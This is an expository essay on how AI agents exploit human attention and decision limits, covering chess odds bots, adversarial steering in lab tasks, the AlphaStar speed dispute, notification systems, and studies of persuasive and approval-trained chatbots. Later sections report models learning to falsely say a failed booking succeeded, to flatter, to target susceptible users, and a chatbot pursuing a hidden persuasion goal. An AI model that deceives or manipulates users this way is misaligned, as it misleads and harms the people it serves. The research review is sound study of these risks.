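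Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, then had a winning score, 20 to 14. The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost 25 to 32. Leela's performance rating was over 100 points higher in the faster games, but most of the slower games came later, when players had more experience against the bot. For the second challenge, which began in March 2026, Leela started without either knight, and Kaufman returned the time limit to three minutes with no extra time.

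### Does the bot's pace make people play worse?

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of the bot's online games by rating and time control, raises the possibility of a psychological effect. Its author won slightly more often than the data predicted and guesses that other people play worse against the bot than against humans because they copy its fast pace. The author also suggests that people who start winning may stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who keep losing play on. A reader adds that people may resign early because the games are unrated and the bot always accepts a rematch. All of these would make the bot look stronger.

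Fast replies could also hurt players who don't speed up in response. Against another person, a player can think during the opponent's turns. In the queen-for-knight games, Leela averaged one to two seconds a move, which left its opponents almost no time to do this. To measure the effect of pace, researchers could add random delays before the bot's moves without changing the moves, give the human the same time on the clock, and compare the mistakes people make at different delays.

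The bot almost certainly did not learn to hurry people. It plays fast because its developers limited how many positions it searched, partly to improve its odds play and partly to run many games on one graphics card. According to a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, Maia does not take the time control into account. If so, quick replies could not make Maia play worse, and playing fast brought no extra reward in training. People may still play worse because of the pace.

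Players have often described the mistakes they make under time pressure. One who had played about 1,400 games against the bots told Kaufman that the bots become especially difficult when only seconds remain, and that it is easy to fall for a stalemate trick after relaxing in a winning position. Kaufman, then 78, generally lost to the queen-odds bot in blitz but generally won with more time.

Chess can therefore show that a program exploits mistakes, and that people make more of them when they are short of time. But it has no separate fronts competing for a player's attention. The whole board is in view, and nothing happens on one side while a player studies the other. A long think uses up time on the clock but doesn't let the opponent make extra moves. A player absorbed in their own attack may still overlook a threat. A network that imitates people can learn to repeat such oversights, but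 it doesn't separate them from errors of judgement.

### Steering people in laboratory tasks

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a similar method in three simple tasks. They first trained a neural network with memory to imitate people who had done an ordinary version of each task. They then stopped training this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second one, the adversary, to steer the first network's behaviour. They tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

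#### Choosing between two squares

In the first task, a person chooses between two squares 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square would pay. Its goal is to make the person prefer one square, the target, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session.

The imitation network learned from 484 people. The adversary then played 157 new people, who chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected without influence. The imitation network had chosen the target 76.4% of the time. The effect was about a quarter smaller with real people, perhaps because the two groups of people differed or because the imitation was inaccurate.

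In simulated sessions, the adversary first rewarded the target square repeatedly. Once the simulated person had settled on that square, it assigned the other square's rewards to rounds in which the person was unlikely to choose it. People see only the result of their own choice, so they never found out about these rewards. If someone tried the other square without success and tended to switch back, the adversary placed a reward there just after they had left. This resembles raiding a base while its owner is looking elsewhere, although in this task even a fully attentive person could not have seen both results.

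During a session, the imitation network tracked the real person's choices and passed a summary to the adversary, so the adversary could respond to that individual. But its skill was specific to the kind of learner it had trained against. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward. This adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the imitation of people to choose it only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on people got an imitation of Q-learning to choose the target only 55% of the time. This is strong evidence of exploitation, because a strategy that was simply better should have worked well against both.

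#### Holding back a response

The second task, known as go/no-go, comes closest to an attack on attention. Over 350 rounds, a person presses the space bar when a common symbol appears and must hold back when a rare one appears, which happens in 10% of rounds. The adversary could change the order of the symbols, but not how many there were of each. It received no information about the person's responses, so it had to rely on when people in general tend to make mistakes.

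The imitation network learned from 770 people who had seen the symbols in random order. Another 139 people then faced the adversary and made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare symbols near the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. It did not put them all there, probably because people would have become alert again once the symbols stopped being rare.

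People made 23% more errors against an adversary that could influence them only through timing. A StarCraft player could likewise make the same number of raids more effective by waiting until the opponent is tired. However, the experiment did not require people to divide their attention between places, and some errors probably came from failing to stop a habitual movement rather than failing to notice the symbol. The researchers also recruited the second group after training the adversary on data from the first, so differences between the participants could explain part of the increase.

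#### Gaining and betraying trust

In the third task, a person receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and can send some to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries to play the partner, one to maximise its own earnings and the other to make both players' totals equal. The imitation network learned from 232 people whose partner had returned random shares.

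The selfish adversary played 209 people and earned significantly more than either a random partner or the fair adversary. It returned a lot at first, which encouraged people to invest, then sharply reduced its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. The fair adversary played 155 people and left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the selfish adversary or the random partner did. If someone sent 10 units, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, so that both had 20. So the same method could make people worse off or produce a fair division, depending on the reward used in training.

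Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary may lead the imitation network into situations missing from its training data, where its predictions are poor. They used very small networks to limit this problem. An adversary in StarCraft would face far more unfamiliar situations, and a small network could hardly predict how people respond to them.

### A simple rule that worked as well

Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, achieved almost the same result in the two-square task without training a network. They entered a hand-written algorithm in a competition with more than 3,000 participants and the same limit of 25 rewards per square. The algorithm relied on people's attraction to regular patterns. It first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on up to every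 fifth. If a person tried the other square, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again.

The 262 people who played against this algorithm chose the target 69.8% of the time, compared with 70% against Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary. The two adversaries faced different participants, so a small difference between the methods could have gone unnoticed. But the results suggest that in a task this simple, a learned adversary is no more effective than one based on a good psychological hunch. Learning may be more useful in games where nobody knows in advance which weakness to target.

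The competition's organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, reached a different conclusion about hunches. Their paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), found that quantitative models of choice were the most successful basis for influencing people. Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math* identifies the winning model as CATIE, which combines several tendencies, such as repeating earlier choices and following trends. The two conclusions probably refer to different parts of the competition. The model-based schedule seems to have won the part for reward schedules fixed in advance, and the pattern-based algorithm won the part for algorithms that responded to each person.

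### Beating a predictable player without seeing the score

Blum and Dutz (2024) show mathematically in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* that exploiting an opponent can require little information if the opponent is predictable enough. In their setup, a player doesn't know the rules of a repeated game and sees only the opponent's moves, never who won a round. The opponent knows the rules but chooses moves in a fixed, biased way.

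Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent always plays whatever would have beaten the player's last move. The player tries rock, paper and scissors in turn, then makes any fourth move. The opponent's moves in rounds two to four show what beats each option. From the fifth round on, the player can predict the opponent's move and beat it every time. If the player's last move was rock, the opponent will play paper, so the player chooses scissors. With *n* possible moves, the player wins every round after the first *n* + 1.

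Other biases take longer to exploit. Under the gambler's fallacy, people believe that a move is "due" if it hasn't appeared for a while. Against an opponent with this bias, who always prepares for the player's least-used move, Blum and Dutz's method wins every round from round 3*n* onwards, or round nine in rock-paper-scissors. Another opponent repeats a winning move and otherwise switches to the next one in a fixed order. Against this opponent, the method loses or draws at most 2*n*² − 2*n* + 1 rounds, or 13 in rock-paper-scissors.

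These guarantees rest on strong assumptions. The game must be symmetric, one side's win must be the other's loss, and every move must beat at least one move and lose to another. The opponent must follow its rule without randomness, and the player must know that rule or have a short list of possible rules that the available methods can handle. Even then, exploitation can be impossible. An opponent who always makes the same move reveals nothing about what would beat that move. An opponent who always chooses the best reply in one game can also look exactly like one who always chooses the worst reply in a game with the opposite rules, and a player who can't tell them apart can't guarantee a profit.

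Blum and Dutz leave opponents who behave randomly to future work, and people are at least partly random. Suppose someone playing rock-paper-scissors chooses the move that would have beaten the last one in 20% of rounds and chooses at random in the rest. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a player who always counters the predicted move gains an average of 0.2 points a round. Results vary so much between rounds that this gain takes about 70 rounds to reach twice its standard error. A StarCraft player makes many decisions in a match, but may face only a few raids similar enough to compare.

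### Learning influence from recorded games

An agent may also learn to influence people from recordings, without a simulated person or live practice. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in the cooking game Overcooked, where two players share a kitchen. Their first agent learned from only 25 games between people. It could combine parts of different games into a new tactic. For example, someone might put a plate on a counter in one recording, and someone might pick up a nearby plate in another. The agent learned to leave a plate near its partner so that the partner would serve the soup, although no one in the recordings had done this deliberately.

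In a second experiment, the agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from their recent moves. Tomato soup earned double, but the partner did not know this. The agent stood in the partner's way when they seemed to be heading for the onions, and went back to its own work when they turned to the tomatoes. Paired with people, this agent earned more than agents that ignored the partner's strategy, and more than an agent that received the same recent history but was not separately trained to recognise strategies.

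Hong and colleagues then paired the agents with a program that always chose onions, whatever its partner did. All the agents did about equally well with it, which suggests that the better agent's advantage had come from changing people's behaviour rather than from cooking more efficiently. The researchers also report that teams earned more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because the first soup takes time to prepare.

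Only ten people took part, and they were cooperating with the agent. In a competitive game, an agent trained with the same method could learn from recordings which raids draw an opponent's army away. However, an opponent would have more reason to resist than an Overcooked partner has to question where the agent puts a plate.

### Modelling one person instead of an average

The Leela bots exploit mistakes that are common among people in general. They don't study the person they are playing, though *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that a future version could analyse a player's past games. A simple example shows what this might add. Suppose half of all StarCraft players bring their whole army home whenever they see a transport, and the other half ignore it. An attacker can send an empty transport as a decoy or a full one as a real raid, with the following gains:

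| | Defender overreacts | Defender ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty transport | 20 | 0 |
| Full transport | 4 | 16 |

An attacker who knows only how players behave on average gains 10 with either choice. One who knows which kind of player they face gains 20 against the first kind and 16 against the second, or 18 on average. If the attacker identifies the kind correctly with probability *a*, the average gain is 18*a* + 2(1 − *a*). At 70% accuracy this is 13.2, so even a rough guess about the individual is useful. If almost all players behaved alike, a model of the average player would do nearly as well and would need no time to learn about each individual.

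The choice competition provides some evidence from real people. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found that their two algorithms, which responded to each person's choices, produced a bias about five percentage points greater than the best schedule fixed in advance. This improvement was modest, since the fixed schedule's bias was already about 15 points above chance. It may also overstate the value of responding to individuals, because the algorithms differed from the fixed schedule in other ways.

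Responding to a person's recent choices requires less information than modelling their character. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary used the same imitation network for everyone and adjusted only to what each person had done so far in the session. A StarCraft agent could similarly start with a model of the average player and update it after each raid.

### How quickly people correct themselves

In the choice competition, people's preference for the target square grew throughout most of the 100 rounds, even though it could cost them money. Those with little preference for either square earned about 28 rewards on average, compared with under 25 for the rest. The algorithm made this mistake hard to notice, because people who rarely chose the other square rarely saw that it gave rewards.

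Chess players get much clearer feedback. They can see how they lost, go over the game and try again. Xiong had a losing record on the first day of the queen-for-knight challenge but went on to win it. Xiong said that earlier practice in one-minute games against the queen-odds bot had helped. Another strong player, with a blitz rating of around 2470, played about 70 games against the queen-odds bot before scoring above 50%. The player who kept falling for stalemate tricks reports getting much better at avoiding them. The bot doesn't learn between games, so people can keep using whatever works until the developers release a new version.

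Some effects of an attention attack in StarCraft are easier for the victim to notice than others. Dead workers are obvious, and a replay shows exactly when the transport arrived, so players can learn to defend against a repeated raid. Players are less likely to notice that a harmless scout drew their camera away and slightly delayed their next unit. An agent that caused many such delays might keep its advantage for longer than one that relied on a spectacular feint.

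## How could one tell distraction from superior speed?

Moving pieces faster can't explain the chess bots' wins, because the players take turns and move one piece at a time. In StarCraft, an agent that attacks on several fronts may win as much through fast, precise control as through the defender's limited attention.

### The dispute over AlphaStar

DeepMind credited AlphaStar's first ten wins to better decisions. It reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and reacted after 350 milliseconds on average. Five days later, it added that rapid-fire hotkeys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

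Critics focused on these bursts. *Did AlphaStar just click faster?*, a forum post, summarises Aleksi Pietikäinen's argument that AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time, while the fastest people cannot sustain more than 500 for longer than a second or two. Boing Boing reports his explanation that the agent had copied people's habit of clicking needlessly, so DeepMind had to set a loose limit, and the agent then developed strategies that depended on superhuman bursts. His account of DeepMind's reasons is a guess. The developers could instead have deleted redundant clicks from the recordings or given the agent a small penalty for each one. Earlier bots with no limit on their actions were not competitive, so speed alone was not enough, but AlphaStar may still have needed it to beat MaNa.

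A former semi-professional player considered the debate misguided, because playing StarCraft well means working out the right commands quickly. MaNa could exceed 600 APM when he flicked between groups of units. He was slower in a fight because he had to decide what to do, not because his fingers couldn't keep up. Likewise, a chess engine wins at speed chess by finding good moves faster. On this view, an agent with a mouse, a keyboard and human dexterity would make much the same "inhuman" plays, and it makes little sense to ask whether speed or skill won the games.

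### What the recordings show

In an analysis for AI Impacts, a project that studies AI progress, Korzekwa found that AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than MaNa in their second game (180 against 270) and had a lower five-second peak (495 against 615). Both averages are lower than those DeepMind reported, which cover more games and may count commands differently.

Totals of actions per minute (APM) are misleading because they count every command equally. Korzekwa, an amateur player, raised his average from 50 to 130 APM by clicking needlessly, and played about as well as before. The professional player Serral once kept up 600 APM for ten seconds, but about a third of those commands came from holding down a key to produce soldiers.

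Korzekwa looked for five-second peaks in actions per minute (APM) during combat. In 15 games between professionals, players often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but their combat peaks were mostly between 200 and 350. Some were higher, but Korzekwa could not confirm any above 400 to 450 after allowing for needless clicks and orders to buildings. One player won with a combat peak of only 215. AlphaStar's lowest peak in a win against MaNa was just under 500, and it averaged more than 500 for over five seconds six times.

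AlphaStar was also perfectly accurate during these bursts and wasted no clicks. If one human command in five is a repeat or a misclick, a player at 300 APM gives 240 useful commands a minute, about half as many as AlphaStar at 500. AlphaStar used no time or commands to move a camera.

Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that this was harder to prove than many critics thought. He relied on his own judgement of when players were fighting, and the software could misplace events by a few seconds, which matters when each measurement covers only five seconds. Pietikäinen's figure of 1,000 APM is about twice Korzekwa's and well above the developers' stated cap of 600 APM over five seconds. Korzekwa's figure is more credible, unless the two analyses counted different things.

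The drop in human speed during combat fits the semi-professional's argument that thinking is the bottleneck. It fits difficulty with aiming just as well, because fighting requires exact clicks on moving units, while much of the fast play outside combat consists of repeated keystrokes. Researchers could have professionals rehearse a short fight until they knew every command in advance, then measure how fast they could carry it out. Deciding is the main limit in normal play if they approach 500 accurate commands a minute, but aiming probably is if they stay near 300.

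Someone who thinks or clicks slowly will be slow even in a single fight, while a distracted player handles one fight well and gets worse when a second begins. Researchers can measure that decline without knowing whether thinking or clicking limits the player's speed.

### What human-like limits can show

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, list seven ways a match between a person and a machine can be unfair: the two may differ in what they observe, how they act, their experience, their knowledge of the game, their computing power, their emotions and their common sense. They argue that only a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could compete on completely fair terms. They also note that people praise a human player for calculating further ahead or staying calm, but may call the same advantage unfair in a machine.

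Matching human reaction time alone does not make an agent's control equal to a person's. OpenAI Five had a 200-millisecond reaction delay, but the AI researcher Mike Cook, cited by Canaan and colleagues, observed that it interrupted spells in ways that seemed impossible for people. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" for matches between people and AI agents.

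David Choi, who worked closely on AlphaStar's interface, argues for human-like limits on the grounds that changing how a player interacts with a game distorts it and can remove the problem that made it worth studying. Chess without time limits becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, while chess with a microsecond per move becomes an exercise in writing efficient code, with little room for planning. Choi therefore treats fairness less as sportsmanship than as a proxy for working on the right problem. In StarCraft, part of that problem is dividing attention between planning, gathering information, responding to surprises and carrying out plans.

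An agent with human-like limits faces this problem too. But if it wins, that does not show that distraction decided the game, because an agent can also outplay someone at equal speed.

Researchers can also remove an agent's mechanical advantage and see how much of its success remains. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. The agents hit their targets 80% of the time, compared with 48% for people. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them, their win rate fell but stayed above that of humans. Accuracy therefore explained only part of their advantage. Speed may explain some of the rest, because the agents responded to a newly visible opponent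 in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people.

*Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the Blade & Soul agents described earlier all had the same average reaction delay and used the same character and skills as the professionals. Reaction delay therefore cannot explain why the aggressive agent won far more often than the other two, but its style may have worked for many reasons besides distraction. To isolate distraction, researchers would have to vary the human players' level of attention.

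### A proposed experiment

StarCraft II's Archon mode offers a workable substitute for the imaginary defender who can attend to everything. Two people share control of one base and one army, and each has their own camera. The pair has the same material as a single player but can watch two places at once.

Researchers could compare two versions of an agent with a human-like limit on its commands. One version could attack in several places at once, and the other could fight in only one place at a time. Each would play against individuals and against pairs. The table gives invented win rates under two explanations of the agent's success.

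| Agent's attacks | Opponent | If distraction explains the gain | If control explains the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several places | One person | 70% | 70% |
| One place | One person | 55% | 55% |
| Several places | Two people | 45% | 60% |
| One place | Two people | 45% | 45% |

Attacking in several places raises the agent's win rate against one person by 15 percentage points whether the cause is distraction or the agent's control, so games against individuals cannot be used to distinguish the two. Against a pair of people, the gain disappears if distraction caused it and remains if control did.

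Statisticians call this difference between two differences an interaction. If *W* is the agent's win rate, the interaction is

*I* = [*W*(several, one) − *W*(single, one)] − [*W*(several, pair) − *W*(single, pair)]

In the earlier formula for the incentive to attack on two fronts, *m* was the effect on an attentive opponent and *d* the extra gain from a distractible one. The first bracket is then *m* + *d*, and the second is *m* + *d*′, where *d*′ is the gain from any distraction that still affects a pair. Subtracting the second from the first leaves *d* − *d*′ and removes *m*, which includes the benefit of good control and the risk of splitting an army. The interaction probably understates the full effect of distraction, because two people can still overlook a third attack.

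The matches don't have to be completely fair for this to work, because an advantage that helps both versions of the agent equally against both kinds of opponent cancels out.

#### How many games it would take

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two win rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of games needed in each condition is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

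Distinguishing a 70% win rate from a 55% one takes about 160 games per condition, or 320 in all. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about 330 games in each of four conditions, or roughly 1,300 in all, because the estimate combines the random error of four win rates. At ten minutes a game, those games would take about 330 hours of players' time, counting both members of each pair. Detecting an interaction half as large would take four times as many games.

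These figures treat every game as independent. Ten people who each play 130 games give less evidence about players in general than 130 people who each play ten. Each participant should play against both versions of the agent, in random order and without being told which one they face, so that differences in skill and learning over time affect both versions alike.

#### Other explanations for an interaction

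Two players have two pairs of hands as well as two cameras, so a pair might resist a double attack by giving twice as many commands. The interaction would then partly measure speed. To control for this, researchers could limit the pair's combined APM to one player's usual rate. They could also add games in which both partners must look at the same part of the map. Those pairs would have extra hands but no second view, so any further improvement with separate cameras would come from watching two places.

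Pairs also have to coordinate. Two players can easily divide the work when attacks come in two places, but in a single battle they may give the same soldiers conflicting orders. These conflicts would help the one-front agent against pairs and create an interaction even if nobody was distracted. Pairs should therefore practise together first and agree who commands the army when there is only one fight.

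A large difference in strength between individuals and pairs could also mislead researchers. Raising the win rate against individuals from 55% to 70% nearly doubles the odds of winning. If the one-front agent beats pairs only 10% of the time, the same improvement in the odds raises the win rate to about 17.5%. The gain is then 15 points against individuals and 7.5 against pairs, so an interaction appears even though the attacks improved the odds equally. Researchers could avoid most of this problem by choosing individuals and pairs who do about equally well against the one-front agent.

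The way the agent is restricted can also affect the result. If the developers block its second attack, a policy trained to use several fronts may leave half its army idle. If they retrain it under the restriction, it may differ from the original in other ways, such as how many workers it builds. Testing both a blocked and a retrained version would show whether the result depends on this choice.

### Measurements within a game

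A game has one result but may contain many raids, so researchers could learn more from each game by measuring how people respond to each raid. The most direct measurement is the delay between the start of a second attack and the first useful command against it. In the earlier worked example, the response to the second of two attacks takes 2.75 seconds if they begin together, but 0.75 seconds if they begin at least two seconds apart. A defender who is merely slow would respond late however far apart the attacks began.

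If response times typically vary by about two seconds, detecting a one-second difference takes roughly 63 attacks in each condition. At five suitable attacks a game, that is about 13 games per condition. The agent should start these attacks at random intervals, because an agent that chooses its own timing may launch two attacks close together only when they are especially dangerous. Closely spaced attacks should delay a pair of defenders less than a single defender.

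Researchers could also compare the timing of attacks with where the defender's camera and gaze are pointed, as suggested earlier for AlphaStar's replays. Suppose a player looks away from home 80% of the time, and 90% of 200 raids on it begin during those periods. If the timing were unrelated to gaze, we would expect 80%, with a standard error of about three points, so the two are probably related. But the comparison should include only moments when the agent had units ready to raid, since it may prepare raids mainly during battles that also draw the player's gaze away from home.

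Even then, the agent may be responding to something other than distraction. A battle in the middle of the map draws away the defender's army as well as their attention, so it would be a good time to raid even a defender who noticed everything. To separate the two, researchers could have the agent play a program that has human-like delays and a human limit on commands but can attend to every front at once. They would define busy moments the same way for both opponents, for example as any fight involving at least 20 units. If 60% of raids on people begin at busy moments but only 40% of raids on the program do, the army's position is a less likely explanation for the difference.

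Equal percentages would be harder to interpret. An agent may have learned to raid during battles because this worked on distractible opponents in training, and may now do it to everyone because it cannot tell which opponents are distractible. Researchers could check this by training a second agent of the same design entirely against programs that cannot be distracted. If the first agent raids during battles more often than the second when both face the same people, it probably learned the habit from playing distracted opponents.

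### Does the agent keep track of the opponent's attention?

An agent can exploit attention without estimating where its opponent is looking. A rule such as "send the transport ten seconds after a large battle starts" would work well against most people. An agent that represents attention would have an internal signal that changes with its estimate of what its current opponent is watching.

Researchers might look for such a signal the way Jaderberg and colleagues studied their Quake agents. They took 200 yes-or-no facts about the game, such as whether the agent had recently seen its teammate, and tested whether a simple statistical model could determine each one from the agent's internal state. The model scored 91% at detecting when both flags were lying away from their bases, compared with 70% for an agent trained by ordinary self-play, where 50% is chance. One artificial neuron was active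 only when the agent's teammate held the flag. The researchers had not explicitly trained the agents to represent any of this.

For StarCraft, the fact to predict could be whether the opponent's camera is on their home base. The recordings contain the answer, although the agent never sees it. If *h* is the list of numbers that makes up the agent's internal state, the model estimates

P(watching home) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

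Researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* to fit some games, then test the model on players it has not seen.

To show that an agent tracks where a player is looking, researchers would have to predict the camera from the agent's internal state more accurately than from the visible positions of units and fights alone. High accuracy by itself would not be enough, because players usually watch the largest battle. If the location of the battle already predicts the camera correctly 80% of the time, an agent that only keeps track of battles will seem to know where people look. The internal state would also have to give better predictions when the player looks away from the largest battle, such as to check their base.

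The agent might also hold this information without using it. Researchers could test this by shifting the agent's internal state slightly in the direction that represents "not watching home" while leaving the game unchanged. If the agent then sends its transport sooner, and shifts of the same size in random directions have no such effect, the information probably influences its decision to raid.

A behavioural test could support this result. In some games, a partner would run the main battle while the defender watched the home base and carefully repositioned a few soldiers there. The battle would look much the same to the agent, but the soldiers' movements would reveal that someone was watching the base. An agent that estimates attention should postpone its raid when it sees these movements. It should still raid if a simple program makes the same movements and the agent has learned that this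 program never responds to raids. An agent that follows only the battle would raid every time.

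## What do the games show about AI and human limits elsewhere?

An agent that learned to distract StarCraft players could not distract anyone else, because all it can do is give commands in StarCraft. But a different system could learn a similar habit if its own training rewarded one. The games suggest three conditions for this:

- The system's objective rises when people make mistakes or fail to notice something.
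- The system gets plenty of feedback from people, or trains against an accurate model of them.
- The system can choose when to act and how to present things.

Three kinds of AI system outside games meet these conditions to different degrees.

| System | Gains from errors or inattention? | Feedback from people | Control over timing and presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications and feeds | Often, because an unwanted visit counts as much as a wanted one | Vast, from everyday use | Both |
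| Persuasive chatbots | Yes, if their goal is to win people over | Little, unless developers train on the results | Mostly wording |
| Assistants trained on user approval | Yes, when people approve of a bad answer | Potentially vast | Mostly wording |

### Notifications and feeds

Like a small raid in StarCraft, a phone notification takes the sender almost no effort and draws the recipient's attention away from something else. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance decides when to send notifications on Douyin, a Chinese video app with over a billion users. One part of the system chooses when to consider a user next, up to 24 hours ahead. When that time comes, another part decides whether to send a notification. Both parts were trained on records of how users had responded to notifications.

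For each user, the system tries to maximise the sum of *r*⁺ − λ*r*⁻ over the day. The reward *r*⁺ is 1 when the user becomes active, *r*⁻ covers bad outcomes such as the user switching off notifications, and λ sets their weight. In a randomised test, the system raised the number of days on which people used the app by 0.28% and lowered the rate at which they switched off notifications by 1.9%.

For someone who uses the app 20 days a month, a 0.28% increase means one extra day every year and a half. Across a billion such people, it adds about 57 million days of use a month. The company can also detect an effect this small. If people use the app on 60% of days, the sample-size formula given earlier requires about 1.3 million user-days in each group, and Douyin records far more than that every day. By comparison, the test of ROA-Star against professionals had only 60 games.

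LinkedIn uses a similar system to choose between sending an alert, putting a silent badge on the app's icon and doing nothing. Its inputs include how many notifications a person has recently received and how long ago they last visited. Ocejo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* that the system increased visits by 0.72% compared with the company's previous learned system.

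These systems learned from people's behaviour when to interrupt them, which no StarCraft agent described here has done. It is less clear that they exploit limited attention. Someone who could attend to everything, like the imaginary defender, would still open a message about a friend's new video if they wanted to see it, but would ignore one that works only because it catches people when they are tired and likely to lose track of what they were doing. The reward counts both kinds of visit equally, so the results can't show how many there were of each. The fall in switch-offs suggests that the system annoyed people less, but people may put up with interruptions that waste their time.

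Social media feeds mostly influence what people see rather than when they see it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned active X users to either a curated or a chronological feed for seven weeks. The curated feed favoured conservative content and political activists over traditional news outlets. People who saw it began following conservative activist accounts and kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. A ranking system can therefore have a lasting effect on what people pay attention to, but this experiment doesn't show that X's system learned to produce it.

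An objective based on engagement can also reward content that people say they don't want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults thought an engagement-maximising feed promoted provocative posts even when they went against users' real preferences. The participants were guessing at how the algorithm works, but a system trained on clicks can learn to favour posts that people can't help looking at.

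### Chatbots that try to persuade

A chatbot has great freedom in what it writes, but it usually has to wait for the user to write first. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on manipulation by a chatbot. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In one condition, the researchers also instructed it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

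In the policy discussions, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of these cues when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The two versions changed people's views on policy about equally, and both changed them more than the cards did. In the investment task, the cues made the model better at strengthening views people already held, but not at reversing them. In the supplement task, the version without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. How often a chatbot uses manipulative language is therefore a poor measure of its influence.

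The model did not learn from its successes in these conversations, so the study shows what a chatbot can do when instructed rather than what it would learn through training. Most of the cues concern emotions or beliefs rather than attention. False urgency comes closest to an attack on attention, because it leaves people less time to think. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation over several turns of conversation, found that goals such as prolonging the dialogue or making the user more dependent pushed models towards emotional control.

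### Assistants trained on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns when its reward is the user's approval. The researchers started with a small language model that its developers had already trained to be safe. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, who gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. The researchers then trained it to make replies like the approved ones more likely, and repeated the process over several rounds.

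The experiments used four settings. In one, users wanted support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them. In another, users asked political questions, and the model learned to agree with even extreme opinions. In a third, it learned to leave out the risks when people were considering something harmful. In the last, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and gave poor ratings if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip.

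These habits appeared within a few rounds. The model also learned to single out susceptible users when they made up only 2% of users, while behaving well with everyone else. The earlier formula for the incentive to attack on two fronts shows why targeting matters. Suppose a tactic loses 4 points of approval with most users but gains 16 with susceptible ones. With 2% susceptible, using it on everyone loses an average of 3.6 points per user, while using it only on the susceptible gains an average of 0.32. Targeting still produces a net gain if the model mistakes up to about 8% of the other users for susceptible ones.

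The model could identify susceptible users fairly easily in this experiment because each conversation came with a description of the user's character. It still targeted them when the descriptions no longer called them gullible. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers deliberately made them give feedback that a model could exploit. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about what a model learns from such feedback, but weak evidence about how often real people give it. Paid human evaluators can also be misled.

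#### Attention, flattery and falsehood

None of the four settings tests distraction. Flattery can work on someone who is paying full attention, and even an alert customer could not have seen that the booking had failed. The model exploited missing information, as in the two-square task. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns, which gave the model little chance to learn about timing.

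*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between manipulating what people believe, how long they keep using a chatbot and what they decide. Attention matters most for prolonged use, but directing it can also affect beliefs without any false statement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of telling someone about recent plane crashes to stop them boarding a flight. The speaker may say only true things but still chooses which facts the listener thinks about.

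A model can also make more false statements without owing its success to them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model and fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other, but both became more popular with the simulated audience. When El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, people preferred the second model's pitch from after training to its earlier one in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The rate of misleading claims in its pitches had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so those claims can explain very little of the preference.

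### Defending computers by misleading attackers

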